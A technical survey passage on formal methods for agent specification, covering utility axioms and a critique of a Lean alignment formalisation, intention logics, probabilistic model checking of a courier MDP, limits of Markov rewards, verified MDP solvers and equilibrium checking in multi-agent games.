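A preference relation is a similar package. It contains a relation p ≽ q, "p is at least as good as q", together with proofs that the relation satisfies the axioms. Here p ≻ q means that p is strictly better, and p ∼ q that the agent is indifferent. In their standard form, the axioms are:

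- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Continuity:** if p ≻ q ≻ r, some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.
- **Independence:** if p ≻ q, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, keeps the order. The same goes for indifference.

Anyone who wants to apply the theorem to an agent has to prove these four things about it first.

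Continuity is a strong requirement. If the courier prefers being on time to being late, and being late to crashing, the axiom requires it to accept some risk of a crash for the chance of being on time. If a crash has a value of −50, the courier accepts any risk below 1/15. A courier that refuses even the smallest risk of a crash has no utility function of this kind. Agents with lexicographic preferences, which put one goal absolutely before another, also have none. Some proposals for shutdown use such preferences.

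Li's printed continuity axiom is mistaken because it requires only p ≽ q ≽ r and p ≻ r, which allows p and q to be the same lottery. If p and q are both a certain on-time arrival and r is a certain crash, the axiom requires some mixture of p and r to be strictly better than p, but independence makes every such mixture worse. Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can therefore satisfy the printed axioms. Li reports checking that preferences based on a utility function satisfy all the axioms, but the printed proof covers only independence. Trying to prove continuity would have exposed the mistake. Requiring p ≻ q ≻ r fixes it, and the rest of the argument then works as intended.

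### From preferences to numbers

The existence half of the theorem states that, for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, there is a utility function u such that

$$p\succsim q\iff EU(p,u)\ge EU(q,u)$$

The proof starts with the best and worst outcomes, which exist because there are finitely many outcomes. For the courier, these are on time, with utility 1, and crash, with utility 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity and independence guarantee that there is exactly one such p.

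A courier that values a crash at −50 is indifferent between being late and a 14/15 chance of being on time with a 1/15 chance of a crash. On the new scale, being late therefore has utility 14/15, about 0.93. The short route has expected utility 0.9, so the courier takes the long one. If a crash is worth −20, being late has utility 13/15, about 0.87, and the courier takes the short route. At −30, being late has utility exactly 0.9, and the courier is indifferent between the routes.

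The proof then replaces each outcome in a lottery with the equivalent mixture of the best and worst outcomes. By independence, the agent is indifferent to each replacement. The result is a single mixture of best and worst, whose weight on the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility. The agent always prefers more weight on the best outcome, so it ranks lotteries by expected utility. In Li's appendix, the printed Lean code constructs u and proves its basic properties, but this last step appears only as an outline in ordinary mathematics.

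The uniqueness half states that if u and v both represent the same preferences, then v = αu + β for some positive α. Such rescaling never changes a choice, and no other change to the utilities preserves every choice, because an indifference fixes where each outcome sits between the worst and the best. Late must lie 14/15 of the way from crash to on time on any scale. With crash at 0 and on time at 1, multiplying by 60 and subtracting 50 gives back 10 for on time, 6 for late and −50 for crash. Li's own illustration, in prose that Lean does not check, contains an arithmetic error. It rescales holiday utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 with α = 4 and β = 1 and gets 5, 3.5 and 1, but the middle value should be 3.8.

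### Adding up several attributes

Designers often build a utility from parts, for example a score for arrival time plus a score for remaining battery. Wakker's additive representation theorem gives conditions under which such a sum can represent an agent's preferences. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) mechanises a conditional form of the theorem that assumes the hardest part of the construction.

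That part comes down to a cancellation condition. In its simplest form, with a, b and c for arrival times and p, q and r for battery levels, it reads:

$$(a,q)\sim(b,p)\ \text{ and }\ (b,r)\sim(c,q)\ \text{ imply }\ (a,r)\sim(c,p)$$

If the two scores are added together, this follows by adding the two equations and cancelling. Li and colleagues give as their main result that the condition cannot be derived from the other axioms, so a designer has to assume it.

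Their examples seem to establish less than that. The main counterexample is itself an additive preference, and the same development proves that every additive preference satisfies cancellation. The example lacks a grid of reference values fine enough for the construction. A second example isn't additive and does violate cancellation, but the only other property reported for it is independence for each attribute separately. It shows that cancellation does not follow from that kind of independence, but neither example, as described, shows whether cancellation follows from the full list of axioms.

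Li and colleagues also ran Lean's audit command, which lists the axioms a proof relies on, and found only three standard ones. They point out that the audit does not list a theorem's own hypotheses. A conditional theorem can therefore pass the audit while assuming most of what a reader wanted to know.

### What the alignment code proves

Li's 2025 paper presents the formalised theorem as a foundation for AI alignment with mathematical guarantees. It defines a package called AlignedAIPreferences, which contains an AI's preferences, a human's preferences and several requirements on the AI.

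One requirement is meant to keep the AI away from catastrophes, but every agent meets it, including one that seeks them out. The requirement is that if a lottery gives a catastrophic outcome any positive probability, there must be some lottery that the AI considers at least as good. That can be the same lottery, since every lottery is at least as good as itself.

Another requirement, deference, is supposed to make the AI follow clear human preferences. According to Li's explanation, the AI should rank p above q if the human prefers p to everything they consider worse than q. The printed code swaps p and q. If a customer with consistent preferences prefers a delivery to a crash, an AI courier that obeys it must rank the crash at least as high as the delivery.

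Users of the package must also supply a utility function and a proof that it represents the AI's preferences, both of which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem was supposed to provide. The function that should construct a utility from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome, which happens to be correct for the only agent the printed axioms allow.

For systems that learn a reward from human comparisons, Li takes it as an axiom that the learned preferences are complete and transitive whenever the data are non-empty, free of direct contradictions and fitted by the model. The axiom is false as written. In the code, a reward model ranks lotteries by expected utility by default, but a user can replace this ranking with a relation that ranks only one pair of lotteries. Such a relation can fit the data without being complete. The error is worse than a missing proof, because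 Lean can derive any statement from a false axiom.

Correcting all of this would still leave the main gap, which is that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about a preference relation, not a program. It guarantees that a utility function exists, but not that the courier's software computes it or acts on it. The software might use the wrong probabilities, run out of time or ignore the result. A theorem about the courier would have to state that, for any two routes, its program returns one with at least as high an expected utility as the other. Lean can check a proof of this for a short function. The −20 courier would pass, since the axioms don't limit what an agent values.

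Li acknowledges the standard objections that people sometimes cannot compare two options, which violates the completeness axiom, and that their choices in the Allais paradox violate the independence axiom. How much these objections matter depends on where the utilities come from. If a designer writes the utility function, comparing expected values ensures that the agent's preferences satisfy both axioms. If the designer infers utilities from the choices of people or of a trained system, both axioms are empirical assumptions that the data can refute.

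Uncertain probabilities raise the same issue. Suppose the courier knows only that the crash risk is between 0.05 and 0.2, and prefers a route only if every probability in that range favours it. If a crash has value −20, the short route's expected value ranges from 4 to 8.5, while the long route's is 6. The courier therefore prefers neither route, and the specification "take the better route" does not determine which one it should take.

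### Decision trees as belief and goal worlds

None of these theorems involves intention. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first presented in 1991, Rao and Georgeff (2013) added probabilities and payoffs to their branching-time logic. PROB(φ) is the total probability of the belief worlds in which φ is true. PAYOFF(ψ) ≥ α means that, in the goal worlds, every path on which ψ holds has a payoff of at least α.

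Both come from the decision-tree translation described earlier, which makes one copy of the tree for each combination of chance outcomes. A copy's probability is the product of the probabilities of its outcomes. The copies, with payoffs on their paths, become the goal worlds, and the translation assigns their probabilities to the matching belief worlds.

Rao and Georgeff's example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives. He can stand for the House again, which he is sure to win, run for the Senate, or retire. He can also commission a poll first. The poll result may be yes, with probability 0.42, or no, and he may win or lose the Senate race, which makes four worlds. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, keeping the House seat 200 and losing the Senate race 100, so he should run for the Senate if his chance of winning is above one half. All the belief worlds contain a branch in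 which he retires, but the goal worlds do not, because he does not seriously consider retiring.

The intention worlds contain only the best branches, which have to be judged across worlds. Phil will know the poll result when he decides, but not the election result, so his plan can differ between a yes world and a no world but has to be the same in two worlds that differ only in whether he wins. The courier likewise has to keep the same route in the clear world and the crash world. If it chose the best branch in each world separately, it would intend the short route in one and the long route in the other, which it could not carry out without knowing which world it was in.

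A designer can now link the numbers to a commitment:

$$10\,\mathrm{PROB}(\text{clear})-50\,\mathrm{PROB}(\neg\text{clear})<6\ \rightarrow\ \mathrm{INTEND}(\mathrm{inevitable}\,\Diamond\,\mathrm{done}(\text{long}))$$

Payoffs appear in this logic as fixed numbers. Its syntax allows weighted sums of probabilities and weighted sums of payoffs, but not the product of a probability and a payoff. Expected utility is a sum of such products, so a general rule to maximise it has to be part of the procedure that selects the intention worlds, and the result is then recorded in the logic.

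### Intention as a reason for acting

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention directly in terms of utility. It uses a causal influence model, a diagram of cause and effect whose variables are decisions, chance events and utilities. Functions specify how each chance or utility variable depends on its causes, and background random variables supply the uncertainty.

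In Ward and colleagues' first example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To find out what he intended, Ward and colleagues ask whether he would still want to light the fire if an outcome were guaranteed without it. If he would get the insurance money anyway, not lighting the fire would be just as good for him, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car would be destroyed anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

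The formal condition compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π′:

$$E_{\pi}[U]\le E_{\pi'}[U\ \text{with}\ Y\ \text{fixed as under}\ \pi]$$

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes Y are held at the values they would have had under π. If the alternative is then at least as good, the outcomes in Y explain the agent's choice. Y must also be minimal, because otherwise it could include side effects. An outcome may count as intended in some circumstances and not in others, so the full definition also selects the smallest set of circumstances in which the outcomes have to be fixed.

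This approach avoids two problems with Cohen and Levesque's definition. A patient who will always believe that fillings hurt still does not intend the pain, because guaranteed pain would not make staying at home as good as going to the dentist. Nobody intends the sunrise either, since Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision actually causes, according to its own model of the world. In the diagram, an intended outcome always lies on a path from the decision to a utility. Alice's car is not on such a path, because no arrow leads from it to Bob's utility.

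The definition covers a single decision, although choosing a policy for a whole decision process can count as one. It addresses the reason for an action, not commitment over time, so nothing in it corresponds to the courier keeping its plan until it learns that the bridge has closed.

An agent's model of the world is usually hidden, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural definition of intention, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed. The two definitions agree for an agent that would choose optimally under every such guarantee and switches policy only for a strict gain. Real systems meet these conditions only roughly. In one test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had translated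 the text in order to teach the user. But besides fixing that outcome, the extra sentence revealed to the model what the text was about.

Even where the definition works well, it cannot replace a safety property. When the −20 courier takes the short route, guaranteeing a crash on the long route would not make the long route more attractive, so the courier does not intend to crash. It intends to be on time, but it still crashes on one trip in ten.

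## Checking probabilities and rewards in decision processes

A designer might accept a courier that crashes on one trip in twenty, but not one that crashes on one trip in ten. LTL cannot express this difference, but a probabilistic model checker can compute how likely an agent is to break a rule and how much reward the agent can expect.

### The courier as a decision process

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of:

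- a set of states, one of them the initial state
- the actions available in each state
- the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step.

"Markov" means that these numbers depend only on the step itself and not on anything that happened before it.

The courier starts at the depot, where it chooses the short or the long road. The short road leads to "delivered" with probability 0.9, for a reward of 10, and to "crashed" with probability 0.1, for a reward of −20. The long road leads to "delivered late", for a reward of 6. All three outcomes end the run, and the utility of a trace is the sum of its rewards. A designer can write such a model by hand or export it from an agent program.

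A policy may choose actions at random and take the past into account. Once the designer fixes a policy, the process is purely probabilistic, and every event has a definite probability. Batz, Biskup and colleagues (2023), in *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis*, note that an agent needs neither randomness nor memory if its only aim is to reach certain states or to collect a reward on arrival. A policy that assigns one fixed action to each state performs as well as any other, or arbitrarily close to it.

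### Questions for a model checker

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator that compares a probability with a limit. The formula P≤0.05[F crashed] means that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.05. PCTL writes F for "eventually" and G for "always". Its formulas have the form

$$\varphi ::= a \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi\wedge\varphi \mid P_{\bowtie p}[\psi] \mid R_{\bowtie r}[F\,\varphi]$$

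Here a is a basic fact about a state, and ⋈ is one of ≤, <, ≥ and >. The trace formula ψ can be "φ at the next step" or "φ₁ until φ₂", with or without a time limit, and F and G are defined using "until". The reward operator R compares the number r with the expected total reward up to the first state where φ is true.

In an MDP, a P or R formula is true in a state if every policy meets the limit from there. The checker therefore only has to find the worst policy. P≤0.05[F crashed] is false at the depot, because a courier that takes the short road crashes with probability 0.1. Tools such as PRISM and Storm also accept questions in place of limits:

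- Pmax=?[F crashed] asks for the highest crash probability under any policy, which is 0.1.
- Pmin=?[F crashed] asks for the lowest, which is 0.
- Rmax=?[F done] asks for the highest expected reward, which is 7.

*Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nie, Du and Zhao, 2024) lists typical questions for PRISM, such as the probability that a failure shuts a system down within four hours, or the worst-case expected time for an algorithm to finish. PRISM also accepts LTL formulas inside the P operator.

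Formulas can be nested. The formula ¬P<1[F depot] is true in any state from which some policy reaches the depot with probability 1. P≥1[G ¬P<1[F depot]] therefore requires that, under every policy, the robot remains in such states with probability 1.

Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026), in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, use such limits for a robot on a grid. The robot moves as intended 70% of the time and otherwise slips left or right equally often. It has to reach each of three goals with probability at least 0.8, visit them in the right order, and avoid a moving obstacle with probability at least 0.7 on each leg. The rules they check can allow more than one move, so PRISM computes the worst case over all allowed moves. In their example, the system rejects one set of rules because it scores 0.793, below the limit of 0.8.

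### Value iteration

To find the highest expected reward, a solver can use value iteration. It starts by giving every state the value 0 and then sweeps through the states repeatedly, updating each value from the previous sweep:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big(R(s,a,s')+V_n(s')\big)$$

For each action, the solver averages the reward for the step plus the current value of the next state, then keeps the highest average. The same method finds the highest probability of reaching a state if the reward is 1 for entering that state and 0 otherwise. Keeping the lowest average instead gives the lowest probability.

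This example applies the method to a model with a loop. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −50 and the long road has a traffic queue. Each minute, the queue clears with probability 0.5. If it clears, the courier delivers late for a reward of 6. Otherwise, the courier waits another minute.

| Sweep | Short road | Queue | Depot | Best road so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | undecided |
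| 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | short |
| 3 | 4 | 5.25 | 4.5 | long |
| 4 | 4 | 5.625 | 5.25 | long |

The queue's true value is 6, which the values approach but never reach. A solver that stopped after the second sweep would choose the wrong road.

Many solvers stop when the values barely change, but the values can still be far from correct at that point. If the queue cleared with probability 0.001, each sweep would add less than 0.01 to its value. A solver that stops at changes below 0.01 would finish after three sweeps and give the queue a value of 0.018 instead of 6.

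Interval iteration avoids this mistake by running a second calculation from above. For the original queue, the upper values start at 10, the highest reward, and fall to 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. After two sweeps the queue's value must lie between 4.5 and 7, so the long road is already certain to beat the short road, which is worth 4. Before starting, the solver has to merge any loops where an agent could stay for ever, because the upper values can get stuck there. Arya and colleagues use this method in PRISM and accept a result only if the less favourable bound meets the limit.

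Another solution is to multiply the value of the next state by a discount factor γ below 1. The error then shrinks by at least that factor with every sweep, which makes a simple stopping rule reliable. But discounting changes the specification, because rewards count for less the later they arrive.

### The best reward within a limit on risk

If a crash has a reward of −20 and there is no queue, the policy with the highest expected reward takes the short road. Its expected reward is 7, but it crashes with probability 0.1, which exceeds the limit of 0.05. Separate queries can show that some policy has an expected reward of 7 and that some policy stays within the limit, but they don't show whether a single policy can do both.

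Multi-objective checking examines several quantities under the same policy. If the courier takes the short road with probability x, it crashes with probability 0.1x and has an expected reward of 7x + 6(1 − x) = 6 + x. Keeping the crash probability within the limit of 0.05 requires x ≤ 0.5. The best policy within the limit takes the short road half the time, for an expected reward of 6.5. Each percentage point reduction in crash risk lowers the expected reward by 0.1.

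In a larger model, a linear program can find the best policy. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the crash probability and the expected reward are both weighted sums of these numbers. However, according to Arya and colleagues, PRISM exports policies only for queries with a single objective.

The courier needs the coin toss, since the only deterministic policy within the limit earns 6. But the risk is 0.05 only before the toss, and it rises to 0.1 once the courier turns into the short road. If the limit must hold at every moment, the designer can fix a policy and check P≥1[G P≤0.05[F crashed]] on the resulting chain of events. Only the policy that always takes the long road passes.

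Adjusting the crash penalty cannot replace the limit. The best policy switches roads at a penalty of −30, and on each side of that point it takes one road every time. At exactly −30, every mixture of the two roads earns 6, so the reward gives no reason to choose an even split.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that a single Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, can rank policies in the same order as a combination of several rewards only if that combination amounts to a weighted sum. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express the goal of maximising one reward subject to a threshold on another, except in special cases, such as when every policy meets the threshold. It also cannot express putting one reward strictly before another, unless the rewards are trivial, equivalent or exactly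 opposed.

These results depend on what counts as expressing a task. Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning algorithm rarely finds the best one. If only the best policy matters, a Markov reward can single out any deterministic policy that does not depend on the past, but it still cannot single out the courier's even split.

They proved a similar result about risk aversion. A designer may prefer a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function to the total reward. No Markov reward can reproduce such a curve over all conceivable traces if the discount factor is at least 0.5, but one may still do so in a particular environment. In the courier's original model, for instance, no two roads lead to the same place, so the designer can change the three final rewards.

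Their last class of tasks concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". For any one known environment, some reward ranks policies correctly, but no single reward does so in every environment. The PCTL formula for returning to the depot can be used unchanged across environments.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simpler tasks that fail. To adapt one of their examples, suppose the courier makes a morning and an evening trip, and has to take the north road on one and the south road on the other, in either order. The state records only the time of day. The value of a policy is then a morning part plus an evening part, so

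$$V(\text{north, south})+V(\text{south, north})=V(\text{north, north})+V(\text{south, south})$$

If both policies on the left are optimal, both policies on the right must be optimal too, so no Markov reward can make only the two on the left optimal.

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, whether a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of traces. They assume finitely many states, deterministic policies, a deterministic reward and a fixed discount factor, and they judge a policy by its value from the initial state. Some tasks have no suitable reward even if the designer can choose the discount factor. For a known environment, a linear program can quickly find a suitable reward or show that none exists. However, a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without having one that works in both.

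*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the theorem as a claim that every finite environment has an inexpressible task. This is too strong, because if only one action is available, there is only one policy, and any reward makes it optimal. The paper also describes a 2023 result by Bowling and others that a Markov reward can represent preferences over policies that may depend on the past if and only if those preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth axiom means that placing the same step before two prospects multiplies the difference between their values by the discount factor.

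The two-road task becomes easy when the reward can depend on past events. A reward machine is a finite automaton that follows the trace and outputs rewards. Its state can record which road the courier took in the morning, so it can give a reward of 1 in the evening if the courier takes the other one. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that recording this history makes the reward Markov again, so standard algorithms work on the combined states of the environment and the machine. The paper also extends the machines to rewards that vary at random.

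Temporal logic and rewards can each express objectives that the other cannot. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, for finite environments and policies without memory. Reward machines, LTL and long-run average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. A single LTL formula is either true or false of a trace, so it cannot rank three outcomes, such as an on-time delivery, a late delivery and a crash.

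### Learning to satisfy a temporal formula

If the transition probabilities are known, a model checker can compute the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula. A reinforcement-learning agent doesn't know them and has to learn from trials. Most learning algorithms need a reward, so many designers translate the formula into one.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward reliably makes an agent maximize its probability of meeting a specification, even one as simple as "eventually reach the goal", however much memory the reward has. Suppose a courier can take a short road or a long one, and gets a reward of 1 for any delivery, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. The short road ends in a crash one time in ten, so its value is 0.9. The long road always leads to a delivery, but it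 has a queue that clears with probability only 0.05 a minute, and the wait reduces its value to 0.84. The courier therefore prefers the short road. A factor of 0.999 would correct this choice but fail if the queue cleared with probability 0.005 a minute, so a designer who doesn't know the probabilities can't pick a factor that is sure to work.

Long-run average rewards do not fade in this way. Alur and colleagues showed that reward machines with average rewards can express both "eventually" and "always". But a machine built from the formula alone cannot express "infinitely often", such as the requirement that a courier keep returning to its depot for ever. They left open whether a machine that also depends on the environment's states and actions could handle every LTL formula. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proved that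 it can, and that rewards without memory are not enough.

A correct reward does not determine how many trials the agent needs. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of trials bounded by a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the environment. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has a PAC algorithm only if the formula can always be shown true or false within a fixed number of steps. "Deliver within 60 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually deliver" and "never crash" do not.

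Their argument uses two environments that look the same until a rare event happens. Suppose the courier is at a junction with two buttons. One opens the way to the customer and the other opens a trap, but each press works only with probability p. In the second environment the buttons are swapped. Until a press works, the courier can only guess, and after N presses the probability that none has worked is (1 − p)ᴺ. To succeed in both environments, an algorithm needs at least

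$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For δ = 0.1, that is about 160 trials if p is 0.01 and about 16,000 if p is 0.0001. Since p can be as small as anyone likes, no fixed number is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several published algorithms on such environments, and the number of samples they needed rose as p fell. Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety and reachability formulas.

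The result assumes that the algorithm must cope with every possible environment. If the designer knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities, PAC guarantees become possible. Without that knowledge, the designer can set a deadline, accept a discounted version of the formula, or use an algorithm that reports the best ε it achieved, which may be too large to be useful. Guarantees in the limit are also possible. The 2024 translation gave the first such guarantee for LTL in general, and *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) gives an algorithm for reaching a goal that, with probability 1, produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, the size of the environment alone is not enough to work out when that stage will come.

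### Proving the solver correct

An answer such as 6.5 is only as reliable as the program that computed it, so several groups have verified MDP solvers in proof assistants. *CertRL* (2020), a library for the proof assistant Coq, contains proofs that value iteration and policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, converge to the best result available to deterministic policies without memory. The proofs assume a discount factor below 1. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) describes the library's main shortcut, a rule called contraction coinduction. Under mild conditions, this rule lets one prove a property of the final values by showing that each sweep preserves it. *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) proved similar results in Isabelle.

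In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Schäffeler and Abdulaziz produced verified, executable programs. They define the value of a policy directly from the probabilities of its traces, and prove in Isabelle that their algorithms find policies that are optimal or within a chosen error of optimal. For runs of fixed length, they verify backward induction, which works back from the last step and needs no discounting. For infinite runs with discounting, they verify value iteration, policy iteration and two faster variants. They also corrected a mistake in a textbook proof. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024) extends this kind of work to factored Markov decision processes, which describe states by several variables instead of listing them one by one.

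The 2022 programs can solve planning problems with millions of transitions, but exact arithmetic slows them down. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz found that they could save much of the time by letting an unverified program do all but the last sweep. This is safe because one verified sweep can check any proposed values. If that sweep changes no value by more than d, the proposed values lie within d/(1 − γ) of the true ones. With γ = 0.95, a change of at most 0.001 means an error of at most 0.02.

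*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) removed the need for exact arithmetic. Its program rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so rounding errors can widen the interval but never exclude the true value. The program is competitive in speed with unverified floating-point solvers. It also computes undiscounted probabilities of reaching a state, which are needed to check a limit on crashes.

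Users still have to trust some parts of the system. Isabelle accepts a theorem only if a small kernel has checked every step, so errors in the rest of Isabelle cannot produce a false theorem. But the kernel could contain an error, as could the code generator that turns the verified algorithm into a program, the compiler or the processor. Someone has to check that the theorem states the intended guarantee. The result also depends on the probabilities in the model. If the true crash risk is 0.2 instead of 0.1, a verified solver will still return 6.5, and the courier will crash on one trip in ten.

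## Properties of several agents that each pursue their own goals

A Markov decision process treats everything outside the courier as random, with known probabilities. That may be adequate for a traffic queue, but a second courier has its own goals, and its actions can depend on what it expects the first courier to do.

Suppose two couriers reach opposite ends of a narrow bridge at the same moment, and each has to go or wait without seeing the other's choice. If both go, they crash. The payoffs, with the first courier's listed first, are:

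| | Second goes | Second waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes** | −20, −20 | 10, 6 |
| **First waits** | 6, 10 | 6, 6 |

An ordinary model checker, given this model and the property □¬crash, returns the trace in which both couriers go. This trace is a correct counterexample but not a very informative one, because a courier that expected the other to go would wait.

### What agents can enforce

In 2002 Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman published alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), whose main operator is about ability. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that the agents in the group C have strategies that together make φ true, whatever everyone else does. At the bridge,

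$$\langle\langle 1\rangle\rangle\,\Box\neg\text{crash}$$

is true, because the first courier can wait. It cannot enforce "the first courier crosses at once" by itself, since the second may also go, but the two can enforce it together.

ATL requires a group operator before every temporal operator. A less restrictive version, $\mathrm{ATL}^*$, allows any LTL formula after ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. According to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), it remains the dominant specification language of multi-agent verification tools.

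In *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023) studied a specification language with probabilities. A formula can state, for example, that some members of a hiring committee can get a candidate they like selected with probability at least one half, however the others vote. If agents see only part of the situation but remember the past, no algorithm can check all such formulas, even for a single agent. Belardinelli and colleagues therefore restricted the agents to strategies without memory. If the group's strategies are also deterministic, adding probabilities makes checking no harder.

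ATL can state that a good strategy exists, but it cannot name the strategy and then ask how a different one would do in its place. Strategy logic has variables for strategies, so it can. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the goals of two agents, the following formula states that a Nash equilibrium exists:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\Big[\big(\exists x'\,(1,x')(2,y)\,\gamma_1\rightarrow(1,x)(2,y)\,\gamma_1\big)\wedge\big(\exists y'\,(1,x)(2,y')\,\gamma_2\rightarrow(1,x)(2,y)\,\gamma_2\big)\Big]$$

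Here (1, x) means that agent 1 follows strategy x. The first half means that if some strategy achieves agent 1's goal against y, then x does too. The second half is the same condition for agent 2. In general, a Nash equilibrium is a choice of one strategy per agent such that no agent can do better by changing only its own.

### Checking only rational behaviour

Requiring a guarantee against every possible behaviour is often too strong. Brice (2025), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, imagines a self-driving car whose first priority is not to kill anyone and whose second is to reach its destination. If all other drivers might conspire to kill the passenger, the car's best strategy is to stay locked in a garage. Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin (2024), in *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, add that modelling exactly how a person or a sophisticated robot behaves may be too hard in practice,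 but writing down what they are trying to achieve is often feasible.

Rational verification therefore checks a property only on traces that could result from rational choices. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, ask two questions about an LTL property φ:

- E-Nash: does φ hold on the trace of some Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold on the trace of every Nash equilibrium?

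The answer to A-Nash for φ is yes exactly when the answer to E-Nash for ¬φ is no, so one algorithm can solve both. When the answer to A-Nash is no, that algorithm also produces an equilibrium that violates φ. Rational synthesis is the problem of constructing the strategies, for instance an equilibrium whose trace satisfies φ.

The bridge game has two equilibria without randomness. In each, one courier goes and the other waits. The courier that goes would lower its payoff from 10 to 6 by waiting, and the courier that waits would lower its payoff from 6 to −20 by going. Neither equilibrium contains a crash, so □¬crash passes A-Nash.

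If the couriers may randomise, there is a third equilibrium. Suppose the second courier goes with probability q. The first then expects a payoff of −20q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 30q from going and 6 from waiting, and these are equal when q = 2/15. When both go with probability 2/15, neither can gain by changing, and they crash with probability (2/15)², or about 0.018. Whether "no equilibrium leads to a crash" is true therefore depends on the solution concept, the definition of which combinations of strategies count as rational.

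### An algorithm for LTL goals

Gutierrez and colleagues give an algorithm for agents that have LTL goals, see the whole state and use deterministic strategies. The algorithm first decides whether any equilibrium exists.

1. It translates each agent's goal into an automaton that reads the trace. Every state of the automaton carries a number, and the trace satisfies the goal if the smallest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The algorithm runs these automata alongside the original game, which leaves the equilibria unchanged.
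2. It goes through every possible set of winners, the agents that achieve their goals. For each loser, it finds the states from which all the others, acting together, can keep that agent from its goal for ever. It then deletes the parts of the game where a loser could escape this punishment and win.
3. It searches what remains for a trace on which every winner achieves its goal. If it finds one, that trace comes from an equilibrium. The winners have nothing to gain, and the others will punish any loser that leaves the path.

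To answer E-Nash, the algorithm adds an automaton for φ in the last step and looks for a trace that satisfies φ as well.

The translation takes most of the running time because it can produce a number of states doubly exponential in the length of the goals. Such numbers grow quickly, and $2^{2^5}$ already exceeds four billion. The second step adds a factor exponential in the number of agents, because n agents have $2^n$ possible sets of winners. The whole algorithm runs in doubly exponential time, and no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case, because the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete. With more than two agents that see only part of the state, the problem becomes undecidable.

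### EVE and yes-or-no goals

The algorithm runs in a tool called EVE (Equilibrium Verification Environment). A user describes each agent as a module with rules of the form "if this condition holds, the agent may change these variables", and gives the agent a goal in LTL. EVE reports whether an equilibrium exists, solves the E-Nash and A-Nash problems, and can output the equilibrium strategies.

Gutierrez and colleagues use two robots on a small grid as an example. Each robot's goal is to reach the opposite corner, and both have to move at every step. In one layout, no equilibrium brings both to their corners without a collision, because one robot has no safe place to move back and forth while the other passes. A slightly different set of obstacles makes a safe equilibrium possible.

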